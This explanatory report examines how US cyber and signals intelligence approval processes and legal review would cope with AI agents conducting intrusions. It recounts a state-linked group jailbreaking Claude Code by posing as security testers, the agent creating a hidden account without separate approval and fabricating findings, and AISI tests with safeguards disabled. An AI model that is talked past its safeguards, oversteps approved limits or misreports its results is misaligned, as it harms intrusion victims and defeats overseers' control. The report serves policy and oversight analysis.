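# Why cyber and signals intelligence units resist AI-directed operations: approvals, fear of exposure and career risk

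## What do cyber and signals intelligence units do, and what would machine speed change?

Military cyber commands defend their own side's computer networks and break into those of adversaries. Signals intelligence agencies intercept communications and take information from computers, mostly abroad. Both must now decide how much of an intrusion to hand to AI agents. These are programs that use large language models to plan a task, run hacking tools and act on the results without a person typing each command.

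AI agents can already do most of the technical work. People usually attribute these organisations' reluctance to use them to the layers of approval and legal review before an operation, the fear of losing hard-won techniques and intelligence sources, and careers that suffer more from a visible failure than from a missed opportunity. Most of the public evidence is American. Much of it is testimony from serving and former officials with a stake in the answer, and the key records are classified.

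### Collection and effects

Collection means gathering intelligence from a target's communications or computers, such as by copying a general's email, ideally without the target noticing. An effects operation disrupts, alters or destroys something on the target's systems, such as by wiping the general's mail server.

Cyber spying and cyber attacks start the same way. The unit needs an exploit, which is a technique or piece of code that uses a software flaw to gain control of a system, or another way in, such as a stolen password. It then needs an access, a working foothold in the network. Often the foothold is an implant, a small program left behind so the unit can get back in. Warner points out in *Intelligence in Cyber—and Cyber in Intelligence* that an implant can sit in a computer for weeks, months or years. The same implant that sends files out can often carry the command that deletes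 them, so a defender who finds one may have no way of knowing whether it was meant for spying or for an attack.

Warner compares the discovery of an implant to the capture of a spy, and thinks espionage moved into computer networks almost unchanged, except in scale. The comparison also explains a long-running dispute inside these organisations between collecting intelligence and carrying out effects operations. An access keeps producing intelligence as long as nobody notices it. An effects operation, such as disabling a mail server, prompts the owner to look for the cause, and the owner may then find the implant, the exploit and every other machine where the intruder used them. Losing an exploit or an access in this way is called burning it.

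In the United States, separate organisations handle cyber operations and signals intelligence, but one officer leads both. The Pentagon established US Cyber Command in 2010 and authorised its main operational force two years later. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), a written statement to a Senate committee, lists the command's three missions. One component, the Cyber National Mission Force, defends the country against foreign hackers. Another runs and protects the military's networks. Four headquarters led by the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines carry out cyber operations for the commanders responsible for regions such as the Pacific or for functions such as transport. Rudd credited the command with bringing cyber effects and intelligence into the US operation in Venezuela, but did not describe the effects.

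The National Security Agency (NSA) is the country's signals intelligence agency. It also oversees the security of the government's most sensitive systems and has a formal duty to support combat forces. Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, an arrangement known as the dual hat. He told the senators that it allows decisions "at the speed of war", though he was assessing his own role. The dual hat also means that the commander who might want to use access to a target for an effects operation also directs the agency that might lose that access.

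### One operation, from target to assessment

Suppose a cyber command wants to disable the computers that a hostile navy uses to schedule fuel deliveries. Governments publish almost nothing about how long each stage of such an operation takes, so we can estimate the times only to a rough order of magnitude.

The work begins with choosing a target. Planners start with a general aim, such as keeping ships in port, and choose particular systems to target. Analysts check what else depends on those systems, since the server that schedules naval fuel may also serve a civilian harbour. This can take days if the intelligence already exists, or months if somebody has to collect it first.

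Next the unit needs to get into the target's systems. It might send a clerk a malicious attachment, exploit a machine that faces the internet, or use access that a collection team already has. This is often the longest stage against a careful defender, partly because the unit spends some of it waiting for a clerk to open the attachment or a contractor to plug in a laptop.

Once inside, operators study the network to learn which machine holds the schedule, which accounts control it, when the backups run and what the security software watches. They do this slowly because a burst of scanning can set off an alarm, so it can take weeks or months. Meanwhile, developers prepare the tool that will do the damage and test it on a copy of the target's set-up, to make sure it disables the scheduling system and does not spread to the harbour. This can take days for an adapted tool or months for a new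 one.

Approval formally comes next, though lawyers and other agencies may be involved from the start. Execution can take only minutes. Assessment then takes days or longer because analysts must find out whether the deliveries stopped, possibly after the navy's technicians have found the implant and cut off the unit's access. A collection operation goes through the same early stages, but at execution it copies data and keeps running.

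### In, on and out of the loop

An AI agent inside the navy's network might control a clerk's workstation and find an administrator's password in an old script. The password would open the scheduling server.

With a human in the loop, the agent pauses before logging in to each machine. An operator reviews the password, the server and the reason for going there, then decides whether to allow the login.

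With a human on the loop, the agent logs in at once while a supervisor watches its activity. The supervisor decides only whether to stop the agent, and in effect approves its actions by doing nothing.

With a human out of the loop, someone chooses the network, the goal and the limits before launch, such as staying off the civilian harbour's machines. The agent does the rest, including making any decisions about the password.

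Real operations mix these. A person may approve the first break-in and the final command while the agent moves freely in between. A label can also overstate how much control people have. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, questions what the human in the loop is doing. A reviewer who redoes the machine's work loses most of the time it saved, while one who only glances at the result adds delay and little safety. The article cites a precedent that did not involve AI, a Microsoft programme in which American "digital escorts" entered changes to government systems for more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding the changes.

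The supervisor on the loop faces the same difficulty. Machine speed means that software sets the pace and acts too fast for a person to approve each step. An agent that takes two actions a second will take 1,200 during a supervisor's ten-minute phone call.

### A hardened network falls in 15 hours

The best recent measurement of that pace comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker can break into without harming anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of them, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

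The institute then spent five months building a harder cyber range called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to see whether a model could find and exploit a path through a security-reviewed network where nobody had planted one. As Zorz (2026) describes it in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the range imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems of accounts and permissions for its corporate, management and research sides. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. The American firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

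Each model started with a connection to the network but no login for the accounts it had to break into. Its goal was to take control of the Windows machines on the research side by recovering the scrambled form of the chief administrator account's password. AISI gave the models no help beyond that goal, so the test clearly counts as out-of-the-loop.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired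 their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

AISI concluded that the results support the "Critical" cyber rating OpenAI had given both models. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can either build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The range is mainly relevant to the second condition.

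Several conditions favoured the models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was also off, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment found in most organisations, though such equipment would probably help an attacker as often as hinder one.

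For an intelligence unit, the most important gap is that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alert. A noisy attacker therefore risked much less than it would on a guarded network. The results don't show whether either model could have done the same work unnoticed, which intelligence collection requires.

### Thirty targets and a handful of approvals

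Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the second case, which involved real victims. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

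The operators built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and passed them to many instances of Claude, working on several targets at once. They got past the model's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and presenting each job as defensive testing. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic had first written "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.

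Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and made the final decisions on what data to take and keep. Anthropic gives timings for two stages of this work. Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and, once it had permission, using it, while the human spent two to ten minutes. Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the human spent five to twenty minutes.

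In the database example, the operator reviewed the findings and approved the final selection of data only after Claude had created a hidden account for future use and downloaded the results. Creating an account on the victim's system was the step most likely to expose the intrusion, and Claude did it without separate approval, even though a count of decision points would show a human in the loop.

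Claude also made things up, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is hard to judge from AISI's test how far that still holds a year later, because success in the test meant recovering one specific password record, and a false claim would have been easy to catch. An agent asked to find whatever is valuable in a ministry's files can be wrong in far more ways.

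All these figures come from Anthropic, which could see only the group's use of Claude. Its records would not show whether the operators also needed permission from superiors. The report is good evidence of how quickly a state-linked group could work once it had decided to act, but it offers little evidence of how long that decision took.

Similar attacks have since become more common. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, though Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Outside the laboratory, defenders have so far mostly met familiar methods used faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

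### Where the time would go

In the example of the navy's fuel schedule, an agent of the kind AISI tested could plausibly cut the labour of getting into the network, studying it and preparing a tool from months to days. It could not make the clerk open an attachment, and against an alert defender it might have to move slowly for the same reason people do. Choosing the target and assessing the result would still depend on intelligence from elsewhere. Because some stages would shrink more than others, approval, which may once have run alongside months of technical preparation, would become a much larger share of the total time.

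The Cipher Brief article therefore argues that a human at the point of decision can be a "structural disadvantage" against an adversary that has removed humans from its own decisions. The argument is strong for the article's main example, which is defensive: a patch waits for human review while an attacker is already using the flaw. It applies less well to offence. Waiting a day for permission matters little to a team that plans to read a ministry's email for three years, but it may ruin an operation to disable an air defence network before a raid.

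The number of operations may matter more than the speed of any one. The reviews that Anthropic timed took between two and twenty minutes, so six of them would take two hours at most, and they did not hold that campaign back. But a unit running 30 intrusions at once, with five decisions in each, would send its reviewers 150 decisions. At twenty minutes each, one person would need 50 hours to review them. If each decision needs a lawyer, a second agency and a senior commander, the AI agents will spend most of their time waiting.

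## Who has to approve a US military cyber operation?

Since 2018 the Secretary of Defense has been able to approve many American military cyber operations without asking the White House, and Cyber Command has some of that authority too. The president still decides the most serious cases. Before a request gets that far, staff write a series of assessments and check with other agencies, and almost anyone they consult can cause a delay.

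The current rules are classified. Outsiders know about them from a leaked directive that is no longer in force, a few released documents, and the accounts of officials, most of whom wanted the military to have either more or less freedom.

### From concept to approval

An operation starts with a written concept of operations, in which planners set out the target, the effect they want, the method and the timing. Their commander then decides whether to pursue it. For the hostile navy's fuel-scheduling server, the planners would specify which machine to disable, for how long, and what the ships should be unable to do as a result. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine*, Pentagon doctrine requires commanders to consider foreign policy and the projected effects before any offensive cyber operation.

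The commander then has to find out whether an existing order covers the plan. McGhee (2016), a former lawyer for the Air Force's cyber operators, writes in *Liberating Cyber Offense* that a commander who wants to cut the power to an enemy-held area can probably send saboteurs, call in an airstrike or fire a missile on his or her own authority. To do it by cyber operation, the commander needs an execute order that allows such operations, and agreement from other agencies and possibly other governments. The power plant must also be on a cyber target list already, and its network must have been scouted beforehand.

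Without an execute order, the unit had to request permission for each operation. McGhee reports that these requests often stalled until events overtook them or the commander used a conventional weapon instead. He was writing before the 2018 changes and arguing for fewer restrictions.

Cyber Command also makes five assessments before it launches a mission, covering the law, collateral effects, blowback, intelligence gain and loss, and overall risk. CyberScoop's *U.S. Cyber Command knows its weapons may one day be used* reports this from documents that the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, obtained under freedom of information law.

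In the legal review, the command's lawyers check whether the operation is lawful and whether the unit has the authority to conduct it. Gary Corn, Cyber Command's top lawyer until 2019, says in CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* that the Pentagon reviews every proposed operation this way. The commander decides after hearing the lawyers' advice, but an unresolved objection can delay a plan. The review is easiest when someone can describe the operation in advance, which is harder if an AI agent will choose its own steps.

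To estimate collateral effects, planners and intelligence analysts have to work out who else the operation would harm. They trace what depends on the target, including hospitals and anything on a no-strike list. McGhee says this can take weeks or months of probing and mapping. The estimate can also go out of date, because the target's owners patch machines, replace them or switch them to civilian use. If the navy's server starts scheduling fuel for the civilian harbour as well, the planners must redo the estimate.

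Blowback is harm that comes back to the United States. The White House's 2012 directive *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, usually called PPD-20, required officials to consider retaliation, damage to American networks or the economy, and effects on the stability of the internet. An adversary may also copy the tool. Major General Karl Gingrich of Cyber Command told reporters that "once you have used the tool, it's out there".

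The intelligence gain/loss assessment compares what the operation would achieve with the intelligence the US could lose. An agency that is already reading the navy's email has a reason to object. If that agency is the NSA, the objection goes to its director, who also leads Cyber Command under the "dual hat" arrangement.

The risk report gives the commander an overall judgement. Gingrich said the command considers the target, the tool, how risky the tool is to deploy, and whether the command is willing to use it at that moment. The last criterion means a commander can refuse an operation that has passed every other review.

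Deconfliction means checking that the operation will not interfere with another agency's activity on the same target. Under PPD-20, planners had to check, where appropriate, with the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments and with the intelligence agencies. They also had to coordinate with the State Department and the CIA station chief (the agency's senior officer) in any country where they would operate or expected effects. McGhee writes that a single partner's objection could shut down the process.

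Approval can be delayed even when nobody objects, because the people who need to answer may be at home. In DefenseScoop's *Are DOD's rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?*, a former military cyber official said that Cyber Command works around the clock, but most civilian officials are away from their desks when it wants to coordinate a target at night or on a weekend. The command can then break the rules to complete the mission or wait until people return to work. A weekend's wait is longer than the 15 hours in which an AI agent can take over a hardened test network.

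After these checks, the request goes to whoever can approve it. This may be the president, the Secretary of Defense or a commander with delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to approve operations within stated limits.

Section 395 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". The definition covers effects operations against countries or terrorist groups outside publicly acknowledged hostilities, if officials rate them medium or high on measures such as collateral effects, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation or unintended detection. The staff who write these assessments before the operation therefore help determine what Congress learns. By then the committees cannot stop the operation, but they can question officials and change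 the law or the budget.

### What PPD-20 reserved for the president

Edward Snowden's disclosures made the text of PPD-20 public in 2013. Its rule would have sent most peacetime attacks to the president, but it was narrower than people often remember. They recall it as requiring the president's signature on every offensive cyber operation. DefenseScoop, for example, writes that the government used to treat such operations much like nuclear weapons in this respect.

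PPD-20 required specific presidential approval for any cyber operation "reasonably likely to result in 'significant consequences'". Those consequences were loss of life, significant damage to property, significant action against the United States in response, serious harm to foreign policy, or serious economic impact on the United States. The head of the agency proposing the operation decided whether it met this test. Serious harm to foreign policy is hard to rule out when an agency breaks into another government's computers, so a cautious agency head had good reason to ask the president.

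The president also had to approve operations that officials intended or expected to have effects inside the United States, apart from certain emergencies.

The broadest rule was probably the one requiring the government to obtain consent from any country where it expected effects, and from any country hosting the American systems used for the operation. A hostile government would not agree to lose its navy's fuel schedule, so the planners would need one of three exceptions. The first applied if the president had already approved a wider military action, which the Secretary of Defense had then ordered. The second covered defensive operations that fell under the right of self-defence, with notice to the other country afterwards. For any other operation, the president had to grant the exception personally, on the recommendation of senior officials from across the government.

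In an emergency, the Secretary of Defense or another agency head could act against an imminent threat or ongoing attack if there was no time to ask the president. The action had to be defensive, non-lethal, limited to what was necessary and unlikely to have significant consequences. The written rule required coordination with other agencies "when practicable" and otherwise allowed officials to notify them afterwards, so McGhee's complaint that even emergencies required coordination among several agencies somewhat overstates it.

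When agencies disagreed over policy, the question went first to a working group of departmental officials and staff from the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Disputes the group could not settle went to the deputies of the cabinet members and then to the cabinet members themselves. The directive set no time limit for this process.

PPD-20 made more allowance for speed than its reputation suggests. It called for policy decisions broad enough to guide later proposals with similar risks, and it gave several agencies six months to report on a framework that would include "levels of delegation". The Obama directive therefore already contained the later idea of approving a class of operations in advance. McGhee's account from four years later suggests that operators had seen little benefit from it.

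The directive left intelligence collection under its existing procedures, except where an operation was likely to have significant consequences. An operator could therefore copy the navy's fuel schedule under one set of rules but had to follow another to delete it, even when using the same implant.

### What changed in 2018

In September 2018 the White House announced that the president had repealed PPD-20. In the briefing, archived by The American Presidency Project, an official said that the new directive, NSPM-13, "effectively reversed those restraints". NSPM-13 is still classified.

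Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) let the president give the Secretary of Defense "well-defined authorities" over time-sensitive military cyber operations, CyberScoop reported. Corn wrote in a 2021 paper, quoted by DefenseScoop, that the person who receives this authority also runs the coordination and approval process, which the National Security Council used to run. Other agencies can still object, but the official who wants to carry out the operation now chairs the discussion and can end it.

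NSPM-13 gave the Pentagon only some of the authority to approve cyber operations. *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) quotes a member of the Joint Staff who said in 2018 that "some things are always going to stay at the presidential level". Sean Plankey, who worked on cyber policy in the Trump White House and had earlier led work on offensive tools at Cyber Command, told CyberScoop that people wrongly assume the memorandum lets the Pentagon act on its own.

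In one of the best-known operations of that period, Cyber Command reportedly struck a Russian "troll farm" on the day of the 2018 midterm elections. The organisation posted propaganda under false identities. Jay Healey, a former White House official, wrote that the strike was part of a campaign "specifically approved by the president", according to C4ISRNET's *Is Cyber Command really being more aggressive in cyberspace* (2019). If so, the president approved the campaign and left at least some of the decisions within it to others. Approving a campaign suits fast operations much better than approving each intrusion.

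Congress made a separate change the same year. American law treats a secret government action abroad as covert action if the government means to hide its role. The president must then formally authorise it and report it to the intelligence committees. The law exempts "traditional military activities", but it was unclear whether hacking a foreign computer counted. Other agencies could therefore argue that a secret military cyber operation was covert action and needed a different process.

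The 2018 statute settled this by clarifying that military cyber operations can count as traditional military activities. Corn describes the change modestly, as clearing perceived legal hurdles, including "a potential interagency objection". Congress also authorised the military to disrupt active, systematic and ongoing campaigns of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Together with NSPM-13, these changes gave the Pentagon a faster way to approve operations and removed one of the main arguments for stopping them. Cyber Command later credited the new process with a tenfold increase in its ability to carry out operations.

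### The State Department tries to get back in

In March 2022, CyberScoop reported that the White House had started reviewing NSPM-13 (*Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*). The article also mentioned an earlier report that a second classified memorandum, NSPM-21, had already amended NSPM-13.

Much of the dispute that followed was about operations in countries that were neither the attacker nor the target. For example, Russian hackers might attack American companies from a rented server in a country whose government does not know about it, and Cyber Command might want to disable the server. The State Department wanted more say in whether to tell the host government in such cases. The Pentagon feared that each warning would delay the operation and might leak.

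The Pentagon and the State Department reached an agreement that May, though the president had not yet signed it when CyberScoop reported the news. According to a Washington Post report that Lin recounts, the Pentagon could previously override the State Department's objection "without explanation and without the White House's knowledge". The agreement would require it to keep the State Department and the White House informed of Cyber Command's reasons for going ahead.

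By this account, the State Department gained a right to an explanation but no veto, a smaller change than some opponents had feared. General Paul Nakasone, who then led both Cyber Command and the NSA, had warned Congress that significant changes could affect his command's work. The chairs of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to study cyber policy, worried that the White House wanted to limit the defence secretary's freedom to act.

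Corn objected specifically to steps that "require case-by-case determinations at the NSC level", because these would defeat the purpose of delegation. He did not mind notifying other countries as a general policy. AI agents would make this problem of case-by-case decisions worse. An agent following a hacker from machine to machine could discover in the middle of the night that the next server is in a third country. If the rules require a fresh decision for every new country, the agent has to stop there.

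### Have the rules changed since?

Katherine Sutton called for another look at both NSPM-13 and the 2018 legislation in May 2025, at the Senate hearing on her nomination as the Pentagon's senior cyber policy official, according to The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails*. She had been chief technology adviser to the commander of Cyber Command and, before that, a Senate staff member. She wanted to make sure the military could respond to faster attacks and "address the incoming impacts of AI", but she did not propose specific new rules.

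By the end of that year, the White House seemed to be planning to re-examine NSPM-13 as part of a new cyber strategy. Four people familiar with the plans described them anonymously to Nextgov/FCW and warned that the plans could change (*Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, 2025).

The White House released the Cyber Strategy for America on 6 March 2026. The following month, General Rudd told senators that it "affords additional operational latitude for cyber to support national security objectives". He did not say what Cyber Command could now do that it could not do before.

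The Trump administration's 2026 cyber strategy does not settle who has to approve an operation. Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026) described it as largely a high-level vision that left specific directives to a later implementation plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of its six parts mirrored earlier government policy. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* argues that the strategy is new mainly in how openly the government talks about attacking, and that it brought official language into line with what Cyber Command was already doing.

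The extra latitude could be a classified change in who may approve what, or a signal that the White House will approve operations more often under the existing rules. Public evidence doesn't show which, and Rudd had an interest in presenting the strategy as a real gain for his command.

No replacement for NSPM-13, or revision of it under the second Trump administration, has become public. In April 2025 Lieutenant General William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting commander, still praised it to senators as the process his command used. In August 2026 the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* still used it as the reference point for military cyber operations. The second Trump administration has its own series of memoranda, including one from June 2026 covered in HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for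 National Security Systems*. A new memorandum could therefore be numbered 13 but be unrelated to the 2018 document.

Sutton now holds the post for which she was nominated, but she cannot approve operations. Sutton (2026) said in a statement to a House committee that her office supervises cyber policy and oversees Cyber Command's administration and support, while the military chain of command controls operations. She also urged the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI quickly and said it would let the force automate work in "lower risk areas". At the time, she was still preparing the department's own cyber strategy.

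### Who should be able to say no?

Corn made the most developed case for delegation in his 2021 paper. He argued that a decision process should help one designated person make the best-informed decision possible in the time available. He called it "a design flaw, not a feature" to let other participants delay that decision indefinitely, because this in effect gives them control without making them answer for the result.

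In the fuel-schedule case, an official at another agency might keep asking for more analysis until the ships have sailed. This is an easy way to block the operation because nobody has to sign a refusal. The commander then has to explain why the ships sailed, while the official may never have to explain the delay.

There is some evidence that the interagency process delayed or stopped operations. McGhee described how one partner could end an operation. John Bolton, national security adviser when NSPM-13 took effect, wrote in his memoir that the process had been "frozen solid". But he also wrote that the Pentagon "didn't want oversight from anyone, including the White House", and that its all-or-nothing approach angered everyone else in the negotiations. Christopher Painter, the State Department's top cyber official under Obama, told CyberScoop that decisions were sometimes slow, but that this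 was sometimes the Pentagon's own fault.

Corn's argument is incomplete because the Pentagon does not bear all the consequences of its decisions either. If Cyber Command disables a server in a friendly country and the government there finds out, diplomats have to repair the relationship. If the operation exposes an implant, an intelligence agency may lose a source. The officials accountable for those losses have as good a claim to a say in the decision as the commander accountable for the ships.

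Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, gave CyberScoop several reasons for wider review. Another country may believe that the United States has violated its sovereignty. Every other government can claim the right to do whatever the United States does. Physical destruction calls for more care than a brief loss of service. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, added that allies worry about being dragged into a confrontation because an American operation ran through their networks. He put France near the top of the list of worried allies.

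Escalation is harder to assess. Daniel pointed out that governments broadly agree on how high an aircraft must fly to respect another country's sovereignty, but have no such agreement for computer networks. Corn partly agrees. He told DefenseScoop that the right to shoot back is "murkier in cyber", in part because international law does not clearly define which activities cross the line. But he thinks officials judge the risk better than they used to, when many discussed almost any operation outside their own networks in terms of nuclear conflict.

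Supporters of White House control also make a democratic argument. A person briefed on the 2022 review told CyberScoop that a commander who is not in combat is normally supposed to check with the president, and that the 2018 delegation was unprecedented. Painter was concerned about coordination, because the White House can combine a cyber operation with sanctions or diplomacy, while a single department tends to use the tools it has. He accepted that a truly urgent attack needs an immediate response, but thought there was often time to plan.

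The two sides disagree less than it seems. Daniel wanted the level of review to rise with the diplomatic risk and the severity of the effect, which would leave minor operations to lower officials. Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, similarly proposed requiring the president's approval for any operation that could reasonably be expected to affect an adversary's nuclear command and control, but not for the vast majority of operations, whose effects are too small to matter strategically. Corn could accept limits like these if officials set them beforehand. The two sides mainly disagree over which operations need the president's approval and whether other agencies can reopen the question once an operation is under way.

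That matters more for AI agents than for human teams. Agencies can argue about a month-long operation while it is going on, but if an agent finishes overnight, they have to do most of their arguing beforehand. Tom Wingfield, a former Pentagon cyber policy official, told DefenseScoop that AI could give senior officials a clearer view of operations and "build in limitations", so that operators would spend less time reporting and waiting for permission. He also expects oversight to shrink as the military gets better at identifying targets, reaching them and containing the damage. That is plausible where the concern is damage to computers, but better software would do less to reassure an ally who had not been told about the operation.

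### A written approval for every package

The newest public rules are in the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum from August. It creates a programme in which approved American companies can break into the systems of foreign criminal groups and disrupt them on the government's behalf. Although the memorandum does not govern Cyber Command, it shows more openly than anything since the PPD-20 leak how an American administration divides the authority to approve such operations.

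Two executive directors run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. They must review every "cyber operations package" and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. Each director approves operations for their own department but must first coordinate with the other. The procedures must also include deconfliction with the State and Treasury departments, the Pentagon, federal law enforcement and the intelligence agencies.

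Wiley notes that the arrangement echoes NSPM-13 in many respects. In both, the president lets officials below the White House approve some operations but not others. Under the August memorandum, the directors cannot approve anything likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. PPD-20 also required the president's approval for operations that risked serious harm to foreign policy or the economy. Those risks no longer automatically prevent the directors from approving an operation, at least in the published text. A classified annex covers some of the workflow and how to account for other agencies' interests.

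The limit is looser partly because the programme targets criminal groups that are not part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. An operation against a gang of fraudsters is less likely to start an international crisis than one against a foreign navy. Officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. That assumption could be wrong, since some governments protect or employ criminal hackers.

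A company that discovers it has gone beyond the approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report immediately. The memorandum also tells the government to use automation to streamline the programme where appropriate. It does not say whether a company may let an AI agent carry out an approved operation.

How often an agent has to stop for approval would then depend on how much each package covers. If a package covers only one break-in, an agent working through a criminal network will need signatures from two departments for each break-in. If a package can cover the whole network, the directors could sign once and the agent could run for days without anyone approving its individual steps.

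## Can legal review cover actions that software chooses for itself?

A lawyer can advise that a military operation is lawful without knowing every step of it. Military lawyers already clear missiles that steer themselves and patrols that will meet people nobody can name beforehand, because they know roughly what each will do. They may know much less about what an AI agent will do inside a foreign network, especially if a single approval covers several days of its work. They can still review the agent's limits, so legal review can cover actions that software chooses, but only if those limits are precise and the agent keeps to them.

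### What the lawyer checks

The lawyer begins with domestic authority, the law that allows a particular organisation to carry out the operation. General Rudd described two chains of authority in his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, before he took up his two posts. Cyber Command acts under Title 10, the part of American law that governs the armed forces. The NSA collects signals intelligence under the Director of National Intelligence and a Pentagon under secretary.

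Copying the hostile navy's fuel schedule is intelligence collection, while deleting it is normally a military activity. A secret operation that falls outside traditional military activities may be covert action. Each category has its own approvers and rules for telling Congress. Collection is also subject to limits on keeping and using information about Americans, and some allied services need a warrant to collect.

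In an armed conflict, the lawyer also applies the law of war. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, which would probably include a server that schedules naval fuel. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Commanders must also take precautions by checking the target, looking for a less harmful way to get the same result, and calling off an attack if they learn it would break the other rules. Hospitals have special protection. Pentagon policy extends the basic principles of this law to military operations outside armed conflict, where much cyber activity takes place.

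The rules of distinction and proportionality apply mainly to "attacks", and governments disagree about whether an operation that deletes data without causing physical damage counts as one.

Lawyers next consider the rights of other countries. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force against another state, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that a cyber operation counts as a use of force if it does the kind of physical damage a bomb would do. Disabling air traffic control so that planes crash would qualify, but deleting a fuel schedule almost certainly would not.

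Below that threshold, lawyers disagree about sovereignty. Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that states' practice was not consistent enough to show a general ban on entering another country's networks without consent. France, however, holds that another state's break-in can violate its sovereignty even if nothing stops working. An American lawyer might therefore approve a step through a server in Marseille that a French lawyer would call illegal.

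The tool needs its own review, in which a lawyer asks whether any treaty bans it and whether operators can aim it at a particular target and contain its effects. A program that deletes one database on one server passes easily. A worm that damages every vulnerable machine it can reach probably fails, because nobody can direct it only at military targets.

### Why an agent is hard to review

A legal opinion on a cyber operation normally covers a named target, a particular tool and an expected effect, and it holds only as long as those facts stay the same. For example, a lawyer may conclude that a commander can use a certain program to delete the schedule on a certain server because the server only schedules naval fuel.

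An agent can change any of those facts after the legal review. It may reach the server through a contractor's computer in a neutral country, which raises the question of sovereignty. If the approved program fails, the agent may write new code, as OpenAI's models did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and nobody will have reviewed it. It may also find a password for a second server and target it next, although nobody has checked whether it is military or whether another American agency is already inside it. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, published in August 2026, includes interference with other American operations among the risks of losing control of an agent.

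Human operators also depart from plans, but when they find something unusual, they usually have time to stop and consult the lawyer, and they have enough experience to know what a lawyer would find unusual. With an agent, someone has to specify in advance which discoveries should make it pause.

Reviewing every step separately does not fully solve this. Burak Oktenli, who researches how to govern the authority of AI systems, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, and that checking them one at a time cannot reveal where they lead. An agent might list the accounts on a network, read a settings file, and then reset the password of an account that runs the navy's software. A reviewer could reasonably approve each step, but if a civilian system logs in with the same account, the reset will stop that system from working.

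Approving a group of targets causes a related problem, because the group can change. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks, or whether the commander's decision covered only the formation. The membership of "the navy's logistics servers" is even less fixed, since an administrator can add a machine or turn one over to civilian use in an afternoon.

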